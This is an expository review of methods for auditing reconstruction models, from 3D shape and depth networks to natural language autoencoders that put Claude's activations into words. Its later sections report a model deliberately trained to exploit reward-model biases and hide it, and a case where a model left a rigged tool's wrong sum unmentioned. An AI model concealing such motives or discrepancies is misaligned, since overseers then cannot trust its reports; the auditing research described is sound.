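
Tatarchenko and colleagues concluded that the networks mainly recognised objects, partly because the networks' score distributions showed no statistically significant difference from those of the recognition methods in the great majority of classes. But two methods can get similar scores in different ways, and the scores were not high. Half of the retrieval results scored below 0.43, and even a score of 0.59 allows obvious differences in shape.

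Their own second experiment gives a more mixed picture. In the first, every chair faced the same way in the output, which makes typical shapes easy to learn. In the second, the output had to show the object as seen from the camera, and the score measured how well the surfaces matched to within 1% of the width of the reconstructed volume. These are the results for four classes:

| Class | Matryoshka Networks | Retrieval | Oracle |
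|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Car | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Filing cabinet | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The network scored better than the oracle on chairs and filing cabinets, which suggests that it did more than return a stored training shape. But it may only have rotated a familiar shape, and the oracle wasn't a strict upper limit because it chose shapes by shared volume rather than by this score. Still, the results in the table don't fit the claim that such networks only classify images.

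Later work made the boundary between recognition and reconstruction less clear. *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021) applied retrieval to small patches instead of whole objects. For each patch of a test image, the software found the most similar training patch and assembled the corresponding pieces of 3D surface. The result was roughly right, although the search took three hours per shape, compared with four seconds for a network. Retrieving and combining parts can produce a new object, much as Miyawaki and colleagues' local decoders could produce a new pattern.

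Researchers also began to test on objects from outside the training collection. *Zero-1-to-3* (2023) used more than 800,000 3D models for training, and the creators of that collection confirmed that it did not contain the test data. *ZeroShape* (2023) introduced a large benchmark for unfamiliar objects. Separate collections prevent a network from returning the same object it saw in training, but it may still recognise a familiar category, such as chairs.

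The current systems use far more data. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that reconstructs objects in cluttered photographs. Its training began with 2.7 million 3D models and later included almost a million real images, for which people had mostly chosen the best-fitting shape from several candidates. In tests with real photographs, people preferred its results to those of other recent systems by at least five to one. Chen and colleagues regard recognition as a legitimate way to reconstruct objects, and argue that a model can handle new objects because they consist of familiar parts.

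That is a reasonable aim, since a photograph doesn't show the back of an object and the model has to fill it in. But a preference test can't establish whether the back is right. Neither can the new benchmark that comes with *SAM 3D*, because professional artists made its 1,000 reference shapes from the same single photographs and had to guess the hidden side too.

Retrieval can also test directly for copying. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance from each generated shape to its nearest training shape, and compared these distances with those for real shapes held out of training. The score is negative if the generated shapes are closer to the training set than the held-out shapes are. For chairs, one version of LAS-Diffusion, an older model that produced near-copies, scored −7.02, and the newer Michelangelo scored 9.25.

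Three sizes of Trellis, a recent model trained on 500,000 shapes, scored −0.67, −1.57 and, for the largest, −2.19 on their whole training set. Pu and colleagues consider this reasonable generalisation, although the largest model's score is below −1.96, which by the usual statistical convention is unlikely to be chance. They generated the shapes they tested from training prompts, which probably makes copying more likely.

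These are tests of shape generators, and most of the models had no photograph to reconstruct from. An auditor could apply the same measure to a reconstruction model, but a good score would only rule out copying. A model that recognised a chair in a photograph and then invented a new one would also score well. To find out whether the legs of the reconstructed chair follow the photograph, the auditor has to compare them with the true legs, using chairs that have unusual legs but are otherwise typical.

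## What happens when one cue is changed and the rest is kept?

A counterfactual test changes one property of the input, keeps the rest, and compares the change in the output with the change that should follow. Unlike a null-input control, it can show which property the model uses and how strongly. To test whether a model follows the legs of a chair in a photograph, an auditor usually has to make the images, because chairs with unusual legs but an otherwise typical shape are hard to find.

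### How to run the test

1. Name the cues that could produce the output, including those that should play no part in it.
2. Work out which output each cue predicts for an edited input.
3. Build inputs for which these predictions differ.
4. Use the same tools to make a matched edit that should change nothing, such as cutting an object out and pasting it back in the same place.
5. Run the model on every version and measure the size and direction of each change.

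Suppose a network estimates a car's distance from one photograph. The camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, the car is 1.5 m tall, and the focal length is 700 pixels. At 10 m, the car appears 105 pixels tall and touches the road 105 pixels below the horizon. At 20 m, both numbers halve to 52.5.

The auditor now pastes in a car that is 105 pixels tall but touches the road only 52.5 pixels below the horizon. Its size implies 10 m and its position implies 20 m. If the network answers 18 m, and if it takes a weighted average of the two cues, the weight w on position follows from

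(1 − w) × 10 + w × 20 = 18

which gives w = 0.8.

One output isn't enough to determine the weight, because a network that outputs 18 m for every car would appear to have the same weight. The auditor should therefore move the car until its position implies 22 m. With a weight of 0.8, the output should rise to 19.6 m, while the constant network would still output 18 m. The weighted average may also fail to predict the output when the cues disagree strongly. If the position implied 60 m, the formula would predict 50 m, but a network could reasonably discard such a position as an error and output 10 m.

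A weight of 0.8 is not a fault in itself. If the two cues have independent errors, it is the best weight when the distance computed from size has four times the error variance of the distance computed from position.

### Position or size in a street scene

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, ran this kind of test on four networks that estimate the distance of everything in a photograph. The two cues correspond to two formulas:

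distance = focal length × true height / apparent height

distance = focal length × camera height / (contact point − horizon)

The first requires the network to have information about how tall cars are. The second works for any object, but only if the road is flat and the network has the camera's height and tilt.

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a moving car. They pasted each one into an empty part of another scene, such as a free lane, and simulated distances from one to three times the original in steps of 0.1. In one set of images, only the object's position changed with distance, in another only its size changed, and in a control set both changed, as they would in reality. They read the estimated distance at the flat front or rear of the car, because the car's estimated length probably depends on its apparent size.

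When both cues changed, three of the four networks estimated the distance well, so pasting had not disrupted their estimates. The fourth, LKVOLearner, overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still roughly estimated the distance, though they overestimated or underestimated it. When only the size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed.

Van Dijk and de Croon's conclusion that the networks ignore apparent size in favour of vertical position is slightly too strong. A network that used only position would have given the same estimates in the position-only set as in the control set. Instead, the estimates shifted, and those from MonoDepth, the network they studied most closely, also became more scattered. Size therefore had some effect, and the simple weighted average does not describe these networks.

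With the second formula, a network could also use either of two cues, the contact point's distance from the horizon or its height in the picture. Cropping the same photograph higher or lower moves the horizon and the contact point together, so the gap between them stays the same, but the estimated distances still changed. MonoDepth's depth maps reflected only about 71% of the shift in the horizon.

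In the example above, tilting the camera down by one degree moves the whole scene up by about 12 pixels. A network that assumed a fixed horizon would estimate that a car 20 m away is 26 m away, and one that corrected for 71% of the shift would estimate about 21 m. Vertical position does carry information about distance, but these networks infer the wrong distance from it whenever the camera tilts.

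Van Dijk and de Croon also edited MonoDepth's input to test how it detects objects. When they pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which occurs in the training data, the network's depth map showed only flat road. When they added a dark shadow underneath, like the one under nearly every car in KITTI, the network detected both. It also detected plain black triangles, and it filled in almost a whole car when given only the bottom and side edges.

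Changing only the colours had little effect on the average relative error, which was 0.124 for the original images, 0.130 in greyscale and 0.128 with false colours. The error rose to 0.244 when each object became a flat patch in the average colour of its class, but only to 0.192 when the flat colours were unrealistic. Contrast between neighbouring regions therefore seems to matter more than colour.

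### Do current models use the same cues?

All four networks behaved similarly, which van Dijk and de Croon took as a sign that architecture and training method make little difference. But they tested all four on scenes from one camera setup, where vertical position is an unusually reliable cue.

A later blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the experiments on DPT, a transformer network. DPT still relied on the contact point, but less than MonoDepth did. An object's size improved DPT's depth estimates but was not enough on its own. DPT also corrected for camera tilt better than MonoDepth did and detected the fridge without a shadow. The post points out that DPT was trained on images from many cameras before KITTI, so either that training or the architecture could explain these differences.

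*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine newer depth models on 13,693 generated variations of 38 artificial scenes. Strong changes in lighting had little effect. Rotating the camera around its line of sight, or changing the focal length, caused much larger errors, even though a person would have no trouble with either. The problem with camera angle that van Dijk and de Croon found therefore persists in newer models.

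In one edit from that study, Nugent and colleagues enlarged an object and moved the camera so that the object covered exactly the same pixels. The models scored well, but the scoring first rescaled each prediction to fit the object's true depth, which removes any error in the overall distance. This edit is therefore not a test of apparent size. The scores show that the models preserved the object's shape, but not that they predicted its distance correctly.

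Current models fail most often on overall distance. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 11 recent models on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes, testing seven of them both with and without camera information. A prediction counted as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. In 78.8% of failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong.

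One of the datasets used by Jiang and colleagues happens to contain a counterfactual pair. A robot arm filmed the same tables twice along the same path, once with objects on them and once without. Adding the objects reduced the average scale error for 10 of the 11 models, which fits the idea that the models use familiar sizes to judge scale. But as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the objects also added texture and geometry, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiar size.

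Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, show a strong preference for vertical position. They produce no depth map, so the findings don't carry over directly to depth networks, but the test design does. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven such models which of two objects was closer. In the rendered scenes and photographs, size and position either agreed with the true order, or one of them pointed to the wrong object. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models, where 50% is chance:

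| Model | Rendered, cues agree | Rendered, size misleads | Rendered, position misleads | Photographs, cues agree | Photographs, position misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 46.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 52.8 |

A score near 50% is ambiguous because the model might be guessing after seeing an odd picture, but a model can score as low as 7.4% only by following something that points the wrong way. Zou and Marttinen also made the misleading cue gradually stronger while keeping the true distances the same. The models became steadily more likely to choose the wrong object, which is better evidence that they rely on the cue than a single comparison would be.

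Ordinary benchmarks contain few cases where the cues conflict. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, counted them in EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about photographs. The farther object was higher in the picture in 80.9% of the depth questions and lower in 10.7%. After further training on two million spatial examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% when the farther object was higher, but fell from 32.6% to 24.0% when it was lower. An average over the whole benchmark would mainly show the improvement.

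### Structures added to a scan

In medical imaging, the property to change is often a small structure. In *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*, Antun and colleagues (2020) tested six networks for MRI and CT. In one test, they added small details such as letters and symbols to the image, computed the measurements that the changed image would produce, and checked whether the details appeared in the reconstruction. In another, they used an optimiser to search for the tiny perturbations that would most damage the reconstruction.

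"On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI" reports that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstruction methods. Nearly invisible perturbations could cause severe artefacts, and a small structural change, such as a tumour, could fail to appear in the output.

The correct response to an inserted structure is known, at least in part, whereas a perturbation found by an optimiser shows that the network is sensitive to something without showing which cue it uses. The correct response to an inserted structure depends on the measurement. Suppose again that an instrument records only the sum of two pixels, (3, 1), and that the auditor adds 2 to the left pixel. The reading rises from 4 to 6. A network that still returns (3, 1) has ignored the change in the reading. A network that has learned that the left pixel is always three times as bright as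 the right one returns (4.5, 1.5). It has registered the added brightness but assigned part of it to the wrong pixel, and the reading does not show which pixel changed.

Small perturbations can still cause hallucinations, as a 2026 study showed for two MRI networks. But when an inserted structure is missing from a reconstruction, the network may not be the cause. The structure may have barely changed the scanner's measurements, as with the cyst that Iagaru and colleagues added. An auditor should therefore compute how much the structure changes the data before attributing the omission to the network.

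In a similar example from depth estimation, Nugent and colleagues added an odd bump to a desk. DepthPro showed the bump at the wrong scale, while UniDepthV2 predicted a flat surface, as a prior about desks would suggest.

### Sound in brain recordings

Some brain–computer interfaces reconstruct speech from signals recorded by electrodes in or on the brain. Researchers often develop them with volunteers who speak aloud during the recording. Roussel and colleagues (2020), in *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals during speech production and sound perception*, found that the sound of the voice can enter the recording. Data from three of the five research centres they examined showed significant contamination. The sound waves probably shook cables and connectors, which produced small electrical signals.

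The contamination affected the high-gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms that many decoders use and that overlaps with the pitch of the human voice. Adding this band made speech much easier to decode in one heavily contaminated recording but helped very little in an uncontaminated one. Roussel and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for contamination before they attribute a decoder's success to brain activity. The leaked voice is a spurious cue for a device meant for people who cannot speak, because they will not produce the sound.

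A null-input control removes the leaked voice and the brain activity together, so an auditor has to vary them separately. The auditor can ask a volunteer to mouth the words silently, which removes the sound but keeps the movements of speech. A decoder that relies on the leaked voice should then fail. However, speakers normally hear themselves, so a drop in performance could also come from the missing brain response to sound. The auditor can also play recorded speech near the equipment with no one connected to it. A decoder that relies on brain activity should then produce nothing intelligible.

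### Opposite responses behind one saliency map

These tests all require someone to choose the cue. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, let a network generate the edit instead, and then use other classifiers to identify what it changed:

1. An autoencoder turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers.
2. The method changes these numbers in the direction that lowers the score of the classifier under test, until the score has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise.
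3. The autoencoder turns the new numbers back into a photograph.
4. A second classifier scores the original and edited reconstructions.

The result is the relative change:

relative change = change in the second classifier's score / change in the first classifier's score

If the first score drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the relative change is −0.5. A value of 1 means the edit changes both scores equally, and 0 means it does not change the second.

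The comparison with saliency maps used one classifier for pointy noses and another for big noses. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all highlighted the nose for both, so the maps did not distinguish the two classifiers. The edits showed that the classifiers tend to respond to changes in the nose in opposite ways. When the method made a nose less pointy, the big-nose score usually rose, with an average relative change of −0.86.

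Cohen and colleagues also planted a known cue by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to a smile classifier. In their example, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method can also distinguish the cues a classifier uses from traits that are only correlated with its target in the training data. Being male was correlated with having a big nose in that data, but editing an image to change the output of either the male classifier or the big-nose classifier had only a weak effect on the other's output.

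An autoencoder can only edit features that it can reproduce, so it may miss other cues. The second classifier can also mislead the auditor. Suppose a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give lower scores to images that contain a beach. Adding a beach will lower both scores, and an auditor who trusts the labels might conclude that the cow classifier relies on chickens.

The method needs a score that responds smoothly to the input, but the score doesn't have to come from a classifier. For a reconstruction model, an auditor could use the brightness of one output patch as the first score and the edge strength of another patch as the second. The auditor would also need a generator that produces realistic inputs for that model, which is much easier to build for photographs than for raw MRI data.

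### Is the edit valid?

An edited input may be unlike anything in the training data. The pasted car in the opening example could be either a 3 m tall car 20 m away or a normal car hovering 75 cm above the road 10 m away, and the training data will contain neither. The network's output may then reflect the unfamiliarity of the input more than its usual weighting of cues. Van Dijk and de Croon's control set is a good remedy because it uses the same pasting without the conflict between cues. Keeping the conflict small also helps, because the edited image stays closer to real ones.

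An edit failed in this way when Cohen and colleagues applied an older method, which adjusts pixels directly, to the smile classifier with the planted cue. The method covered the face in small swirls, which lowered the smile score but left the eyebrow score unchanged, so an auditor using it would have missed the cue.

The edit may also change several cues at once, because some cues cannot vary alone. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) explains that a camera must be above the ground to see converging lines on it, and raising the camera also makes distant objects appear higher in the picture. The paper therefore varies the ground texture and measures the effect of converging lines relative to that of height in the picture.

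Good scene design can separate other cues. Min and colleagues placed objects on the walls, floor and ceiling of a tunnel. Moving an object around the tunnel's cross-section changes its height in the picture but not its depth, and each pair of objects had 16 × 16 combinations of positions. Sideways position also changes, but averaging over many combinations can balance it. Zou and Marttinen measured size and position in the finished picture, because perspective can make these differ from what the scene settings imply. They adjusted each scene until the cues had the intended relation.

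An edited input may still contain traces of the original. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested AI agents that answer biology questions by analysing data files. These agents are not reconstruction models, but the same problem arises of whether an answer came from the data. During development, one agent read a file name in the header of a compressed file and discovered that two sets of data had been swapped. Some files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence.

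Zhang and Li dealt with this by changing every copy of the relevant data and passing all versions, including the original, through the same file-writing program. Reconstruction needs the same care, because if only the edited scan is compressed an extra time, the network may respond to the compression. If the software reads scanner settings from a header, the header has to match the edited data.

They also checked that each edit had its intended effect. Before the experiment, they chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, such as the cell type in which a gene is most active. They then made three kinds of edit and recomputed the statistic after each edit. Null edits, such as reordering the cells, left the supported answer unchanged. Withdrawals removed the evidence, and flips made the data support a different answer.

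Flips were especially informative. In one withdrawal, Zhang and Li deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as the only option left. Across 18 questions, agents running Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their answers were correct, responded to a withdrawal and followed a flip. On ten questions about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed a flip from 58% to 93%, which suggests that prior knowledge had sometimes kept the agents from following the data.

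Erasing a lesion from a scan may not show whether a network uses the data, because a network that always draws healthy tissue will also respond correctly. Moving the lesion to the other side of the brain is a harder test, because a network can only draw it in the new position by using the input.

### What a response proves

If the output follows a valid edit and stays the same under the matched edit, the model depends on the changed cue in the cases tested, though it may also depend on others. Zhang and Li prove a related limit for a single run on unedited data. For any answer and any record of how the model reached it, there could be another model that behaves identically on those data but differently on edited data. The same reasoning applies to a finite set of edits, since two models can agree on every version the auditor tried and differ on the next one.

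A change that has no effect is even harder to interpret. A depth network might use an object's size only when something hides the point where the object touches the ground. Changing the size of a fully visible car would then have no effect, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network cannot use size. Repeating the change with the contact point covered would show that the network uses size as a backup.

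The information may also be present inside the model without reaching the output. In the rendered scenes where vertical position was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 42.8% of the time, but Zou and Marttinen could read the correct order from its internal activity in 99.0% of cases. Strengthening that internal signal raised accuracy to 71.4%. A counterfactual test measures what the output depends on, which is what users of the output need to know, but it can underestimate what the model has extracted from the input.

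Testing every combination of cues is rarely possible. Van Dijk and de Croon list eight cues to depth in a single image, which would give 256 combinations even if each cue could only be present or absent. They tested the two cues that seemed most useful in street scenes. Someone using such a network in a warehouse, where other cues may matter more, would have to choose and test a new set.

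## Do models that put a language model's activations into words read those activations?

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Some of the information in an activation never reaches the output. For example, Zou and Marttinen recovered depth order from inside a vision-language model, though it was missing from the model's output. A detector built for one property finds only that property, so several groups have trained language models to describe in ordinary English whatever an activation contains.

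A model that puts activations into words is a reconstruction model. Its input is an activation, and its target is a description of what that activation represents. Nobody has the true description to compare the output with, and a language model can write a plausible description from very little information.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study, the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for three Claude models at Anthropic, the company that develops them. The procedure is:

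1. Run the target model on a text and copy the activation h of one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted where the model expects the vector for a word. The verbalizer generates a text z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model that ends at the layer h came from. A linear map with an added constant converts its final state into an estimate ĥ.
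4. Adjust both parts to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a lower error more likely.

An unmodified copy of the target model generates nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training needs a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets, listing the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to this starting point. The reconstruction objective alone does not require readable English, and in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while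 reconstruction improved.

### Uses in model auditing

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. They searched the data and found such examples.

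In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, supported this interpretation.

The method also helped uncover a motive that researchers had planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor that used the descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

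### What does the reconstruction score measure?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

For example, if activations have a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average and the mean squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

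A high FVE on new activations shows that the verbalizer uses its input. The reconstructor receives only the description, so if the verbalizer ignored the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average, which scores 0 and so serves as a null-input control.

It does not show that every statement in the description comes from the activation, or that the description includes what an auditor is looking for. If a hidden motive accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the FVE by only about 0.01.

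A description can also score highly if it contains only the surrounding text. The target model computed the activation from that text, and the reconstructor starts with the same layers, so a verbalizer that copied out the whole text would give the reconstructor nearly everything it needs.

### Text inversion

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this problem text inversion. It studies activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). Much of that training consists of predicting the tokens before or after an activation's position, so an oracle can work out the nearby text and paraphrase it. This explained many of the oracles' apparent successes on safety-relevant tasks.

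Other answers were either too vague to be wrong or confidently false. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post by Jakkli, gives an example in which the target model was counting arrangements of plates in a circle, and the oracle's answer mentioned the letters of the word BANANA.

Text inversion, which means recovering the input text from an activation, does read the activation. But an auditor normally has that text already, and anything the description adds about the model's intentions may be inferred from the text by the verbalizer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested inversion alone by training networks to recover the input text from activations. The best recovery from a single activation was poor, with a BLEU score of 13. These rough texts were still enough to match the verbalizers on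 some tasks, so success on those tasks does not show that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited the descriptions from natural language autoencoders to under 500 tokens and trained on longer texts, so a description can't copy a long text in full. But some descriptions quote sentences from the text, and the warm start teaches the verbalizer to summarise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of how informative the descriptions are.

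### The same text with different secrets

An experiment by Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates the activation from the text. They took four open language models for which Anthropic had released verbalizers and fine-tuned three copies of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then applied the released verbalizers, which had never received activations from these copies.

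Across the twelve fine-tuned models, the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. These include positions in the models' own replies, where hints could have revealed the word. Prompts that asked for the secret and contained none of the three words provide stronger evidence. At positions where the text was identical for all three copies, descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

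Only the activations differed, so the verbalizer must have read the word from them. The text and the verbalizer's weights were the same, so neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference.

The descriptions were still misleading about the word's role. In the published excerpts for one prompt, they presented the moon, ships or snow as the subject of a quiz or word puzzle, not as something the model was concealing. The descriptions at most positions did not mention the word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words, so a missing mention is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

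The test with the planted motive lacked this control. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the fine-tuned target, so its own weights contained the same knowledge of the supposed biases. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named an invented Oxford study from the target's training data, even for generic prompts. An auditor could check where these mentions came from by feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer.

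Verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which is weak evidence that the activations mattered. Whether a description came from the activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge hardly matters for finding the motive, since that knowledge came from the target, but it matters to anyone who treats the description as a record of what the target was computing at that token.

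### Confabulation

Descriptions also contain confabulations, which are claims that the activation does not support. Auditors can most easily check claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right about themes more often than about names and quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

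Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured three properties separately, with a language model as the grader:

- For recoverable information, the grader received only the description. It answered questions about the source text, picked the true continuation from ten options, and predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
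- For contextual support, the grader compared each claim with the source text.
- For writing quality, it counted unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages in the description.

For Anthropic's four released autoencoders, the grader answered 79% to 86% of the questions about the source correctly and picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time. But the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while a description from one of the retrained autoencoders gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gives a real name, and the spelling of the false surnames may have helped the reconstructor.

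Some of these unsupported claims may still be true of the activation. If a description says a model plans to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit", and the text so far doesn't contain that word, the grader will mark the claim as unsupported even if the model has such a plan. The figures therefore measure disagreement with the text and probably overstate how often descriptions misreport the activation.

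Knowing the topic might be enough to pick the right continuation, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test. They paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the grader who lent the book. They divided the grader's probability of answering correctly with the right description by its probability with the other text's description, and used the natural logarithm of that ratio as the score. During training, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. The final scores correspond to ratios of about 3 to 11, so the descriptions contained more than the topic.

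Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points. Still, better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different warm starts reconstructed activations about equally well but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility.

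### Different distributions, the same reward

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward also overlooks some useful information. The autoencoders scale each activation h and each reconstruction u to length 1, so the squared error is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u

Many activations can fit the same description. If their mean is μ, the lowest average error any reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖. The reward therefore depends only on μ, not on how the activations are distributed around it.

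Suppose there are four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. Their mean is zero, so the lowest average error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also have a mean of zero, so the description leaves the lowest average error at 2.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is somewhere between the two. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves towards right and the error falls. The reward is the sum of these reductions in error over many noise levels. In this example, it comes to about log 2, or one bit, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

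The table compares the two methods for the three retrained models. All figures are percentages except the writing defects, which are counts per description.

| Model | Method | Questions about the source | Continuation | Target's behaviour | Unsupported claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
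| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the recoverable information and made fewer unsupported claims, although most of its claims were still unsupported. It did somewhat worse at predicting the target's behaviour for two of the three models. The argument about means does not explain the drop in unsupported claims, because the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues caution that the two sets of runs differed in other ways, so the change of reward may not explain all of the improvement.

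### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the reconstruction objective. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises what it does. In their example, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the rest of the description with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

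In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, removing true claims from descriptions increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones did. This might suggest that the score rewards truth, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the experiment removed only claims about the input text and so tested none about what the activation does. Removing false claims related to the text also increased the error more than removing unrelated false claims, which is expected if the reconstructor responds to how closely the wording relates to the text.

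They are right that a high score can't prove a claim about what an activation does. But their conclusion that the score is completely insensitive to such claims is too strong. They accept that a claim raises the score when its wording moves the reconstruction closer to the activation. If the activation encodes a plan, correctly naming that plan could raise the score in this way.

### Changing the activation

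Checking what an activation does requires changing it and observing the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "habit" became "house", and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the original activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

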